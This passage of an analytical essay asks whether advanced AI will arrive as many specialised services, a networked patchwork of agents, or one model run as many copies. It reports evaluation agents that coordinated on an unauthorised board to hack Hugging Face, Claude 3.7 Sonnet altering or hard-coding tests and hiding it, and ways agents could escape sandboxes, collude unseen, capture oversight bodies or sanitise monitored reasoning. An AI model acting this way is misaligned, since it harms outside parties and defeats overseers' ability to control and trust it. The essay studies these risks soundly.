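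Competition could also merge services by removing the people who coordinate them. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI recommends or on the way another carries it out. The company would have no reason to keep the executive, and that would leave a system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. Even if the executive stayed, something has to decide which services to combine for a new task. An overseer service would need broad knowledge and would have to follow plans over long periods, so it would be much less bounded than a translation service. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which would return them to their disagreement about whether divided systems can compete.

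According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that the shareholder-value scenario was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. He partly answered the worry about merging by arguing that agents in a group can compete with and criticise one another, so the group need not behave like one agent with one goal. Developers could have some AIs propose solutions while others compete to find flaws in them. If the critics have different knowledge and no memory of earlier rounds, they have little opportunity to collude. But a company that wants all its services to work toward the same goal has the opposite incentive. Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the whole system as a topic for further study.

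### What language models changed

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The essay's author got the impression from the report that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, though Drexler may not have intended this.

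In 2023, Drexler conceded that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single general technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He still thought his abstract model fitted well, because developers were adapting general models to particular roles through further training or just a prompt. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. One can count AI systems by their weights, processes, goals or owners. Drexler dropped the claim that there would be many separate sets of weights, but kept the claim that there would be many processes with limited tasks.

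Two of Drexler's other arguments had weakened by 2023. In 2019 he had argued that a unified general agent would be more complex than a collection of services. Language models put broad abilities into one system, and he wrote that this undercut the argument significantly, though not decisively. He had also argued that nobody would have much reason to build general agents. In 2023 he still saw no compelling value in them, but he thought language models might have made them easier to build and that somebody would probably do so anyway. He was not reassured that these models seemed to have no goals of their own, because a prompt can make one play a character that does, even one that plans to conquer the world. He continued to recommend "open agencies", arrangements of task-focused agents that people can inspect and direct.

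### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, apply a similar idea to a world that already has AI agents, and credit Drexler as a forerunner. They define AGI as AI that can perform any task people can routinely perform, and propose that it may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is an AGI alone. Some of these agents might form groups that act as one, as a company does. Others might only trade with each other, coordinated by prices, as in a market. The main difference from CAIS is that nobody has to intend the result. Agents that find, instruct and pay one another could become generally capable together while their developers think only about their own products.

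Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four agents producing a financial report. Agent A divides up the assignment and asks agent B, which has a search tool, to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse trends in the figures and the news. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together they can produce a report that none of them could have produced alone.

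These agents differ mainly in their tools, but a developer could give a single agent search, document reading and code execution. The hypothesis depends on differences that are harder to remove. Tomašev and colleagues point to the uneven skills of current models, which can reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. They also note that developers often build knowledge of a field, and a set way of reasoning about it, into an agent's harness. This helps in that field but can hurt elsewhere, so two agents with the same underlying model may have different strengths.

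The economic argument for specialized services is that the best general models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. Suppose a company handles a million routine requests a month, and a general model costs ten cents a request while a specialist costs one cent. The general model would cost $100,000 a month and the specialist $10,000. If the specialist fails on 5% of requests and the company sends those to the general model, the bill rises to $15,000. That is still a large saving, provided the company can cheaply identify which answers are wrong. If checking each answer costs eight cents, the total rises to $95,000, almost as much as using the general model for everything.

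Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to keep a price advantage even if general models become much cheaper. They think progress will look more like building good routers, programs that send each request to a suitable agent, than building one model that does everything. A lower price gives companies a reason to use many agents for work that one general model could also do. But it doesn't show that the group can do something no member can, or that a team of specialists outperforms one general model.

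Agents also need to be able to find and use one another. Without a common standard, engineers would have to build 1,225 separate connections to link every pair of 50 agents, whereas a standard lets them adapt each agent only once. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in 2024, gives AI systems a common way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol does something similar for communication between agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in individual agents.

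How quickly a network forms would then depend on the cost of adopting agents. Electricity and information technology at first lowered measured productivity, because companies had to reorganise before they benefited. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to emerge. If the cost falls close to zero, the network's complexity could grow faster than people can build safeguards for it.

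Once connected, AI agents have some advantages over human colleagues. They can exchange information very quickly, and a single coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of management. They may also be copies of the same model, which Tomašev and colleagues expect to reduce conflict within the group. But copies also share the model's gaps, which counts somewhat against the patchwork idea.

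### An arrival without a date

Because tests of individual models could miss a patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate with each other, looking for stable, busy clusters that might act as an "intelligence core". All these measures could rise gradually, so there might be no particular day when anyone could say AGI had arrived. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to watch trends as well as set thresholds.

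The network no longer passes the proposed test if one of its agents learns to do everything alone, even though the network's abilities have grown. Evaluators would therefore need to run the usual tests on individual agents as well as collective tests on the network.

A patchwork could also appear suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator, the program that divides up work and assigns it. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each within the reach of some agent in the network, and the job succeeds only if the orchestrator picks the right agent for every step. An orchestrator that picks correctly 80% of the time completes the job with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. One that picks correctly 98% of the time completes it with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, even though the agents themselves haven't changed. Whether this gain counts as a discontinuity depends on whether the earlier trend line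 measured correct choices per step, where the gain looks modest, or finished jobs, where it looks enormous.

Adding an orchestrator would not require retraining the other agents, so people who watch only for large training runs would get no warning. Tomašev and colleagues say a person might introduce the orchestrator, or it might arrive by a more automated route. They also think a patchwork could emerge without one, if agents can look each other up in public directories and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

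The network may also include people, which could make the idea trivial. If agents can call on a person for anything they can't do, the combination can do whatever people can. Tomašev and colleagues raise this objection and answer that it depends on how much the people do and who is in charge. If the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the combination a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

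The distinction is sensible, but it fits poorly with another part of the paper, which describes AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people's main role is to orchestrate and verify. People who orchestrate the work are doing more than narrow tasks for the agents, so such an economy would fail the test for a network that includes people. The test is probably the better guide, because it makes the label depend on who makes the decisions.

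### Safeguards for a network

A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork AGI might have no developer to test it. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may hold. The first is the market's rules, under which agents trade inside a sandbox with controlled access to the outside world, each agent has an identity linked to a legal owner, and automatic circuit breakers slow or halt activity when it becomes dangerous. The second sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting malicious prompts and stopping when an authorised person tells it to. In the third, people and automated systems watch for collusion and for signs of an emerging AGI. The fourth is outside regulation, including legal liability, insurance, international standards and limits on how much power one group of agents can accumulate.

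Tomašev and colleagues think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe and slow transactions between agents more easily than they can correct reasoning inside one model. Like Drexler's argument for transparency, this depends on people being able to understand what passes between the parts. But agents may sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues note that economists have shown pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating, just by observing the market.

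The sandbox is hard to secure because agents are valuable largely for what they can do in the outside world, and they could escape through any channel that lets them act there. Safety checks add cost and delay, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers will pay more for certified agents. Enforcement also needs a central body to run the registry and the circuit breakers, and a powerful company, or the patchwork AGI itself, might take control of that body.

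## One model run as many copies, and whether the copies act as one

Tomašev and colleagues expected a group of agents to have less conflict if its members were copies of one model. In a third view of advanced AI, developers create such a group by training one very capable general model and running it as an enormous number of instances, which do most of the thinking for a company or even an economy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this view its slogan in 2024 when he wrote of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

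The citizens of a country want many different things, so the slogan leaves open how far the copies would act together.

### A workforce from one set of weights

A company that wants a second excellent engineer has to find, hire and train one, but if a model can do the job, the company only has to pay for the computing power to run another instance. In his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks people focus too much on how clever a single model will be and overlook the advantages of being able to copy it. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over thousands of copies, so it can afford to give the model deep expertise in every field the company uses. It can also copy a whole team that worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

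Patel expects copying to change management even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself and depends on filtered reports. An AI version of him could run as many copies as the company had chips for, replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every product plan. Patel concludes that such a company would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when people hired to do a job have aims of their own. But the problem would arise again between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. Patel gives the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms would work.

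Hanson asked why a company with excellent tools would stop trading with everyone else. One possible answer is that a firm that can produce any specialist internally by copying a model has less reason to pay another firm's mark-up. Patel expects firms to grow much larger for this reason, though not necessarily to merge into one. A firm needs an outside check on whether its internal plans work, which market profits and losses provide.

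The number of copies could become very large. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth a year in effective computing power. Over ten years, that would be a ten-billion-fold increase. If developers used all of it to run today's models, they could run ten billion copies for every one running now, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

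That is an upper limit under those assumptions, since better models may need far more computing power per instance, and developers will want much of the supply for research and training. But the conclusion doesn't depend on growing budgets. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a fixed job by about three quarters each year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

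### Pooling what the copies learn

Instances of a current model don't automatically learn from one another, because a conversation leaves the weights unchanged. Patel imagines a central model that sends out specialised copies and then absorbs what they have learned through written summaries, the networks' internal representations or targeted edits to the weights. Written summaries already work, since one agent can read another's notes. Exchanging internal representations would preserve more detail but would have the opacity that worried Shah. Patel also mentions that sticking to discrete tokens may have an advantage, because compressing a thought into a message can force the sender to work out what matters.

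In a November 2025 interview, Patel put a stronger version of the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Patel argued that if instances of one model learned every job in the economy at the same time and then combined what they had learned, the model would in effect become superintelligent, even if no AI ever did any AI research. This route differs from Good's intelligence explosion because the gains come from doing ordinary work in many places.

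Sutskever agreed that such a system could bring very rapid economic growth, but he expected several of them to appear at roughly the same time. He also expected companies to specialise, because once one had spent heavily on becoming superb at litigation, others would have little reason to repeat the effort. Patel objected that the first company with a human-like learner could put an instance in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would turn out differently. His intuition deserves some weight, but he didn't identify a flaw in the argument.

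Asked what a million copies of himself on a server would achieve, he predicted diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. He said that even models from rival companies are much alike because they learn from the same data in their first stage of training, and that differences emerge mainly in later stages.

Patel had reached a similar view about learning on the job by the time he wrote *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thought the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their clients, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed.

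In a comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested thinking about the "corporation-within-a-corporation" instead of the individual agent. He is the lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which copies of one company's model form a collective inside the company. The collective might study its members' records, notice a skill they lack, build training exercises for it and update the model. If it needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but had 20,000 copies gathering experience at a human pace, it would learn the job 20 times as fast, covering a year's learning in about 18 days. Kokotajlo accepted that this works only for skills that can be practised in parallel. A collective couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it can't send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars.

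The copies that pool what they learn may not be identical either. Patel expects many of them to be distilled models, smaller networks trained to imitate a larger one, each with extra knowledge of a particular job. A legal specialist and a data-centre specialist would then have different weights from the start. Frequent merging could keep them similar, but their weights could diverge further if merges were rare. A firm that wants both deep specialists and a single mind would have to keep working to limit that divergence.

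### Dispositions, information and goals

Identical weights guarantee that copies of a model share dispositions, but not that they share information or a goal, so having the same weights does not by itself make them one agent.

Dispositions are the tendencies that training gives every copy. For example, the instances on the two rival travel firms' help pages will have similar manners and blind spots, but they don't share information or a goal.

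Shared dispositions can still help copies coordinate. Suppose two instances that can't communicate must save their work under the same name, chosen from a list of 100. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. If the model's training makes each instance choose one particular name 90% of the time, they will match about 81% of the time. An observer might mistake this shared habit for a secret agreement.

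Instances need a channel to share information, such as a shared log, a message board or a file that several agents can read. A channel lets them divide up work and build on one another's results, but it doesn't give them a common purpose. For example, the two travel firms' instances could use a channel only to bargain with each other.

To share a goal, the copies must all treat the same outcome as worth pursuing, even when pursuing it hurts their assigned tasks or another copy gets the credit. Patel's claim that copying a chief executive removes the principal-agent problem depends on the copies sharing a goal in this sense, but copying guarantees only that each manager has the original's dispositions. The managers will cooperate if they inherit a wish to see Google prosper, but if each inherits a wish for its own department to grow fastest, 30,000 copies will compete for the same budget.

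There is still a good argument for the single-agent view. If training left a model with a lasting aim for the world as a whole, every instance would have that aim from the moment it started, without recruitment or negotiation. Each instance would also have good reason to expect that the others shared it. A human conspiracy of the same size would have neither advantage. The argument therefore depends on whether training produces such aims and whether they stay the same across instances.

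### When a group counts as an agent

Philosophers have studied a similar question about companies, courts and committees. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent if, roughly, it forms a picture of how things are, has aims for how they should be, and acts on those aims based on that picture. The members don't have to be alike, so a well-run company can meet this standard even if its staff disagree about almost everything outside work. A thousand instances of one model answering unrelated customers don't meet it, even though their weights are identical.

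Members who are individually consistent can also form an inconsistent group. Suppose a travel firm will open a new route if and only if demand is high and costs are low, and it has three instances of a model vote on each condition and on the route. The first votes yes on both conditions, the second only on demand, and the third only on costs. Only the first votes for the route. So the group holds by two votes to one that demand is high and that costs are low, but it rejects the route by the same margin, which contradicts the firm's rule. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

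Identical weights don't rule out the dilemma, because instances may have read different documents and models usually choose their words partly at random. To avoid it, the group needs a procedure, such as voting only on the two conditions and then applying the rule, or letting a coordinator decide. Whether a group is an agent therefore depends more on how it is organised than on how similar its members are, though similar members may be easier to organise. Anthropic's team of planner, coder and evaluator is arguably an agent for the few hours it spends on an application, after which the group no longer exists. Those who worry about many copies acting as one are concerned about a group that keeps its aim after its assigned job is over.

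### Preferences that grow more consistent

The best evidence that models have stable preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers described 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

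They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one set of scores. Each outcome *x* has an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some wavering, and the model should prefer *x* to *y* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* averages 2 and *y* averages 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose *x* about 84% of the time. The scores predicted choices better in larger models. Circular preferences, like those of the trading program, became rarer. Random answers would put a quarter of all sets of three outcomes into a circle, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

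Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility when valuing gambles. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could estimate the scores from the models' internal activity, and their estimates were more accurate for larger models. They concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

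The pattern in the choices is unlikely to be noise, but the method may make models look more consistent than they are. The models state preferences about imaginary outcomes and give up nothing when they choose. Averaging over both orders also hides some inconsistency. If a model picks whichever option comes first, the two orders cancel out, so it appears indifferent between the outcomes and its strong preference for one letter is hidden. Because the models could not decline to choose, the test can't distinguish Thornley's preferential gaps from exact ties. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign of more complete preferences, but a model could become more decisive just by getting better at answering forced questions.

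The models' preferences are tied even more loosely to their actions, since even the best models failed to name their top-scoring option in a sizeable share of the open-ended questions. The preferences were also fairly easy to change. The researchers trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Larger models were less favourable to having their preferences changed, giving lower scores to futures in which their strongest preferences had flipped. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

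The experiment is good evidence that copies share dispositions, because the answers fitted a common ranking even though each came from a separate query. It is much weaker evidence that they share a goal. Two instances that both want global poverty to fall want the same thing, but if each wants to receive the kayak, they are competitors, even though they gave identical answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It is unclear from the questions whether "its own" refers to one conversation, every running instance or the weights, and how far copies would side with one another depends on which is meant.

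Different models' preferences also grew more alike as the models became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably because their training data overlaps. Similar values are therefore not limited to copies of one company's model. If similar values were enough to make a single agent, rival companies' models would already be partway to becoming one.

### Failures that grow less consistent

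Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what happens when models get things wrong. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas a "hot mess" should fail differently each time. To tell these apart, they borrowed a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 11 the other half averages 9, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 4 and its total error is 5. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 0.8 for the second.

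They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming jobs graded by automatic tests, and questions about safety-related behaviour. In every setting, a larger share of the error came from variance when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts were about as accurate as the shorter half, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

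Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions but tended to err less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to move toward it reliably.

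Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A critique on LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with how future AIs will fail. An excellent model would score as highly incoherent if its rare errors were random, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. The critique also says the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, which are AIs that hide an aim until they have a chance to act on it.

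Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted that parts of an accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it to make clear that the measure covers only how errors divide into bias and variance. But he defended the main idea, arguing that a scheming model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. If a model's deviations are mostly variance, he said, any goal it wasn't trained to pursue is unlikely to stay the same across instances or over time. He made an exception for models whose training rewarded the wrong goal.

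His reply answers the complaint about the definition better than the complaint about schemers. Many copies could share a hidden aim only if they were consistent with one another, so the measure is relevant here. But the tasks mostly had clear right answers, and a schemer would have little reason to reveal itself on a science question. A model could make random errors in ordinary work and still have a consistent aim that appears only when the stakes are high.

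One of the paper's smaller experiments may matter most for a population of copies. The researchers collected 320 attempts by o4-mini at each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model that answers 7 or 11, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance from 4 to 0.125 but leaves the squared bias at 1, so the share of error due to variance falls from 80% to about 11%. A group of erratic copies can thus be far more consistent than any of its members, but the remaining error is mostly the mistake they share, which is a reason to be careful about using copies to check one another's work. Averaging also has limits for agents acting in the world, which, as Hägele and colleagues point out, usually can't undo a step and try it again.

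The averaging result also helps reconcile the two studies. Mazeika and colleagues combined many one-letter answers, which removes much of the scatter and reveals the underlying tendency. Hägele and colleagues measured the scatter itself, on tasks that could take many steps. A model can have steady preferences on average while its individual instances behave inconsistently during long tasks. Whether a large group of instances behaves more like the average or the individuals depends on whether they can pool their judgements.

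### The Hugging Face incident

The first prominent real case for testing these ideas came in July 2026, when some of the agents in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In its own August report, OpenAI dated the attack to 11–13 July and said it had identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

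So agents can coordinate on a large scale without being asked, while their operator believes they are separate. They exchanged an average of almost 60 messages or files per agent, far too many to be explained by a shared habit like choosing the same file name. The agents had opened a channel for information that their operator did not intend them to have. Anyone who counts running processes and treats each as independent could badly underestimate what such a group can do.

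The incident also seems to go against the idea that long-running agents fail in scattered ways, since hundreds of them went wrong in the same direction. Communication may explain some of this, because agents that read one another's messages can correct or copy one another, unlike the isolated attempts in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Sohl-Dickstein's exception may also explain some of it. METR found that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents whose training rewards high scores would plausibly share an interest in the scorer without sharing any wider plan.

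The agents also showed signs of shared dispositions. Pachocki writes that they kept to a boundary against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training. This is what we would expect if training had firmly taught all of them one prohibition but not a more general respect for limits.

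It is harder to say whether the agents had a common goal in the stronger sense. They were all in the same evaluation, so each may have joined because the attack served its own assigned task. In that case, they were more like students sharing notes on an exam than one mind with many bodies. About 500 agents didn't take part, and the totals alone don't show whether they refused, never saw the relevant messages or were busy with something else. If all 500 refused, agents with similar training made opposite choices about the same proposal.

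A lasting common goal would have to continue after the evaluation ended. Evidence for one would include agents giving up points on their own tasks to help the group, or new instances taking up the same project on an unrelated job without reading the old messages. An attack that lasted about three days within a single evaluation can't establish either. But it shows that a group can do serious damage without a lasting goal, as long as its members pursue similar goals at the same time and can communicate.

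Operators may also find it harder to tell a temporary alliance from a lasting one. Pachocki reports that OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write before they act, and that this method is becoming less reliable. One cause is that models increasingly mix this reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages during training, which can teach a model to make its written reasoning look acceptable.

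## Whether tools turn into agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could run commands as well as suggest them. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a critic of the single-agent view, had argued that even a very advanced AI wouldn't need that power. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, later renamed MIRI. He objected that it had overlooked the difference between a tool, which informs people, and an agent, which acts.

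### A machine that only advises

Karnofsky thought an AGI could work like Google Maps, which compares routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and misleading her would serve no goal of the program. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The tool then shows that action to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can leave out the instruction to act. Nearly all the software Karnofsky knew of could run as a tool, so he thought people should expect the same of AGI by default.

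He answered several objections he had already heard. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites itself, which they assumed would be an agent. He replied that developers could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. Others said that gathering data is itself a way of acting. He answered that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more, and that people can let it collect some kinds without asking once they have seen that this is safe. Some teams might still build agents to gain power over their rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

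Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that showing someone a plan is much harder than it sounds. A driver can read a route on a map, but many plans can't be shown so simply. If someone had asked the chess computer Deep Blue why she should move a pawn, the full answer would have been a search through billions of sequences of moves. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, people couldn't work out whether the protein would fold as predicted. Developers could tell the system to prefer plans that people understand, but it would then be choosing explanations for their effect on the reader. If it were scored on what the reader ends up believing, it might offer a falsehood that produces that belief.

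The calculation is also complicated. No program can examine every possible plan, so the plan it finds depends partly on which plans its methods make easy to find. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing new algorithms. A tool that could outdo them would have to be capable of original research, even if it only printed the answer.

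He also denied that software gives advice by default. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Designers involve a person only when her judgement is worth the cost and delay.

His point about explanation is strong, but it applies to some cases more than others. A laboratory can test a protein even if nobody there can predict how it folds. Plans that people can't try out on a small scale, such as a national economic policy, are harder to check. People can also still refuse advice they only half understand. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could not yet state precisely what people gain by having to approve an AI's suggestions.

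People might also use that chance to hand over control. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes a user asking a tool for the best plan within the user's means. The AI is the user's most powerful resource, so the best plan may well be to let it carry out the job. The user would then hand over control by following good advice, even if the tool had no hidden motive.

### Why acting pays

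The pseudonymous writer Gwern developed the case against tools in more detail in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for pressures on the people who build and buy AI, which Gwern argued are both commercial and technical.

The commercial argument for agents is that they don't have to wait for a person, as tools do. Suppose software can decide a refund request in two seconds and an employee takes two minutes to approve each decision. In an eight-hour day the software could decide 14,400 requests, but the employee can approve only 240. If the company has her check one decision in 20, she can cover 4,800. Managers might make that change simply because they notice she rarely overturns a decision, without the reckless race for power that Karnofsky had pictured. The saving depends on mistakes being cheap, so a bank would be foolish to treat large transfers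 the same way.

Gwern's technical argument is that systems become more capable when they can make choices, and that useful choices exist at every level. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, software can choose which examples the network sees next and how much to change the weights after each batch. Other programs can choose the network's design.

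A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. For example, a system might have to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a component fails, when each test shows only whether the component survives one temperature. If the test temperatures are random, the system needs on the order of 1,000 tests to find the answer to within about a degree. It needs only ten if it chooses each test to halve the remaining range, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In simple problems like this, the number of tests needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε with random data but only to log(1/ε) with well-chosen data. Most real problems are messier, and the gain from choosing data is usually smaller.

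Some skills are almost impossible to learn from a fixed set of random attempts. If a robot arm has to make ten correct moves in a row to grip a cup, with four options each time, only about one random sequence in a million (4¹⁰) will succeed. A robot that gets feedback after every move can find the sequence in 40 tries at most. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It reached professional level by learning to predict moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that had not appeared in human games. He adds that a tool trained only on routine human examples may also be unsafe, because it will fail badly as soon as something unusual happens.

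But Gwern counts far more things as actions than Karnofsky does. A network that focuses on one corner of a photograph has not done anything in the world. AlphaGo learned by acting, but a Go player could use it as an adviser and make every move herself. The technical argument is therefore mostly about how developers will train AI, and less about whether the finished product has to act without permission. Large language models are also a partial counterexample, since they got much of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text. The commercial argument applies more directly to finished products.

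### Agents that stop

Drexler's idea of agents as products is one answer to Gwern. Drexler pointed out that earlier writers based their picture of a rational agent on an idealised model of human decision makers, and engineers don't have to copy it. They can sell an agent with one job, a budget and a deadline. Gwern gives reasons for customers to pay for software that acts without waiting for them, but not for software that keeps acting after the job is done.

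*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that companies make AI more agent-like because it is good business. It doubts that they can decide where this stops, because the book argues that training on harder tasks makes systems more driven. In programming tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that simply returned the answers the tests expected, or altered the tests, though nobody had asked it to. Some users reported that it also hid what it had done.

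This example shows that a limited task doesn't guarantee limited methods, though it doesn't show that the model had a goal beyond its assignment. Drexler's answer therefore requires both a deadline and someone to check how the agent did the work, and checking becomes harder as the jobs get longer.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, raises the separate concern that anyone who can build a well-behaved general agent could probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved one. It quotes Drexler as saying that he takes the importance of such concerns for granted.

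### What companies have sold since 2020

OpenAI (2020) announced its API on 11 June as a general "text in, text out" interface to models from the GPT-3 family. The API was close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because the customer set the goal in a prompt, often with a few examples, and the model ran only until it had completed the text. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who would use it. It listed keeping a person in the loop as one way to make an application safer.

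OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing them. The income would pay for its research, most firms would find such large models too expensive to run themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the technology. By September, the company had received tens of thousands of applications for what it called its first commercial product (OpenAI, 2020).

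But a text interface doesn't ensure that a person reads the output, because a customer's software can run it as a command. Karnofsky had expected programmers to decide whether to include an instruction to act, and the API let any customer's programmers make that decision.

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview. The user set the goal one message at a time, the model stopped after each reply, and the user was the main check on the reply's quality. Much of the training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Human trainers ranked replies, OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings, and ChatGPT learned to produce replies that the second model scored highly. Gwern had expected reinforcement learning to produce agents, but with ChatGPT it helped make a better tool.

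It also produced a mild version of the problem Yudkowsky had described. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and that it was often wordy, partly because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. Training had rewarded the model for how its answers struck people, which is not quite the same as how well they informed people, so it could mislead them without intending to.

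The larger change came in July 2025, when OpenAI released an agent that combined two of its earlier products. According to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the company combined them because one could click and type on websites but couldn't analyse much, while the other could write detailed research reports but couldn't log in to websites. Users gave the new agent a whole task, such as planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients, and the agent chose the steps and tools and worked on its own virtual computer. They could also have it repeat a task, such as producing a report every Monday morning.

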